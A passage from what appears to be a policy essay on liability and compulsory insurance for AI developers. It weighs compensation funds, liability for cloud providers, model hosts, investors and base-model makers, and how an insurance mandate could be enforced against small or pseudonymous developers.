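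A small developer outside the pool could also free-ride on it. If victims of a derivative model won damages from the large company that made the original, and that company could not pay in full, the pool would cover the difference, even though the small developer who made the derivative had contributed nothing. Friedman notes that his scheme depends on courts finding somebody liable, so the pool would pay nothing for harm caused by an untraceable model.

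Legislators could compensate these victims from a general fund instead. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes no-fault schemes that pay people quickly without deciding who was to blame. A fund could help someone poisoned with the aid of an anonymously released model, but it would not make the model's developer more careful. Trout argues that such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation. His example is the American oil-spill fund, whose main income is a fixed tax on each barrel, regardless of how carefully the company handles its oil.

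### Charging the companies a developer depends on

Small developers rely on others for rented computers, funding, base models and hosting. If these suppliers had to pay when a developer could not, they would have a reason to vet the developer first, but they might instead refuse to deal with small developers at all.

Suppose a cloud company has 100 small AI customers and earns $50,000 from each. One of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and the others are harmless. If the cloud company were liable for that harm, its expected damages would be $10 million, twice what it earns from all 100 customers. It would drop them all unless it could identify the dangerous one.

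Now suppose a safety check reliably identifies the dangerous customer. If the check costs $30,000 per customer, the cloud company will pay for it, keep the 99 harmless customers and still make almost $2 million. If it costs $60,000, the checks will cost more than the customers bring in, and the harmless developers will lose access to the company's computers along with the dangerous one. Supplier liability therefore works best where checks are cheap and accurate, and where each customer is valuable enough to justify the check.

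Model hosts are in a much worse position than cloud companies. A website that lets anybody publish a model for free may earn almost nothing from each upload, so even spending $100 to check each one could be too expensive. Section 230 may currently protect hosts from liability. If they became liable, they might accept models only from well-known companies. A narrower rule could make a host liable only if it kept a model online after receiving credible evidence of danger. This would leave most uploads alone but would come too late for copies already downloaded.

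Investors have more influence over a start-up. A fund with a $50 million stake and a seat on the board could demand safety tests before a release, and would have a strong reason to do so if it were liable for more than its stake. But an investor who owns 0.1% of the company has no such influence, and under the same rule might refuse to invest in AI. Funds could also hold each investment through a separate company with no other assets, in which case extending liability to investors would achieve very little.

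The maker of a base model is often the richest party, and it can take precautions before anyone modifies the model. The ARCH Act, for example, would make large developers liable for some catastrophes caused by derivatives for five years. It is unclear whether base model developers are liable under current law, especially across borders. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model and gives patients false information. Patients may have a reasonably clear claim against the local company, but the American developer's liability is unsettled.

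Holding base-model makers liable for derivatives would encourage them to test how easily others can remove their safeguards. It could also persuade them to stop publishing weights, which would hurt university researchers who use the models to study safety. By contrast, Trout's exclusive liability would protect cloud companies and investors from claims entirely. That makes insurance easier to sell, but the approach works only if the exclusively liable party is insured.

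### Who would check that developers had insurance?

Nuclear operators cannot easily avoid buying insurance, because they must prove to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that they have cover and can lose the licence they need to operate if that cover is inadequate. Most small AI developers, unlike nuclear operators or Texas oil producers, have no licence that an official could take away.

A legislature could require cloud companies to see proof of insurance before renting out a large amount of computing power, and model hosts to see it before publishing weights. The start-up and the biology company would probably comply, because they have business customers and a reputation to protect. Someone who retrains a model on a home computer would not need a cloud company, and could avoid the host's check by using a foreign website or sharing the file directly.

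The penalty for ignoring the rule would have to come before any harm occurred, since a person with $5,000 would not fear a fine after a catastrophe. To impose it, officials would first have to find the person behind the pseudonym. Compulsory insurance would therefore influence the individual about as much as negligence law does, while adding costs for developers who obey.

Requiring everyone who releases a model to carry insurance would also resemble licensing without a threshold. Nobody could lawfully publish without an insurer's agreement, so a refusal would amount to a ban. Unlike a public regulator, an insurer need not publish its reasons or hear an appeal, and it would have no incentive to consider a free model's benefits to other people. A student whose model could do no serious harm might be unable to publish it because the premium would not cover the insurer's cost of examining it.

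Lawmakers could exempt harmless models or require only a token amount of insurance, as the nuclear rules do for the smallest reactors. They would then have to decide which models were harmless. A compute threshold would be the easiest test to apply, but it would exempt the biology company. A test of dangerous capabilities would be more accurate, but somebody would have to run it on every model before release, including those from developers who did not intend to buy insurance.
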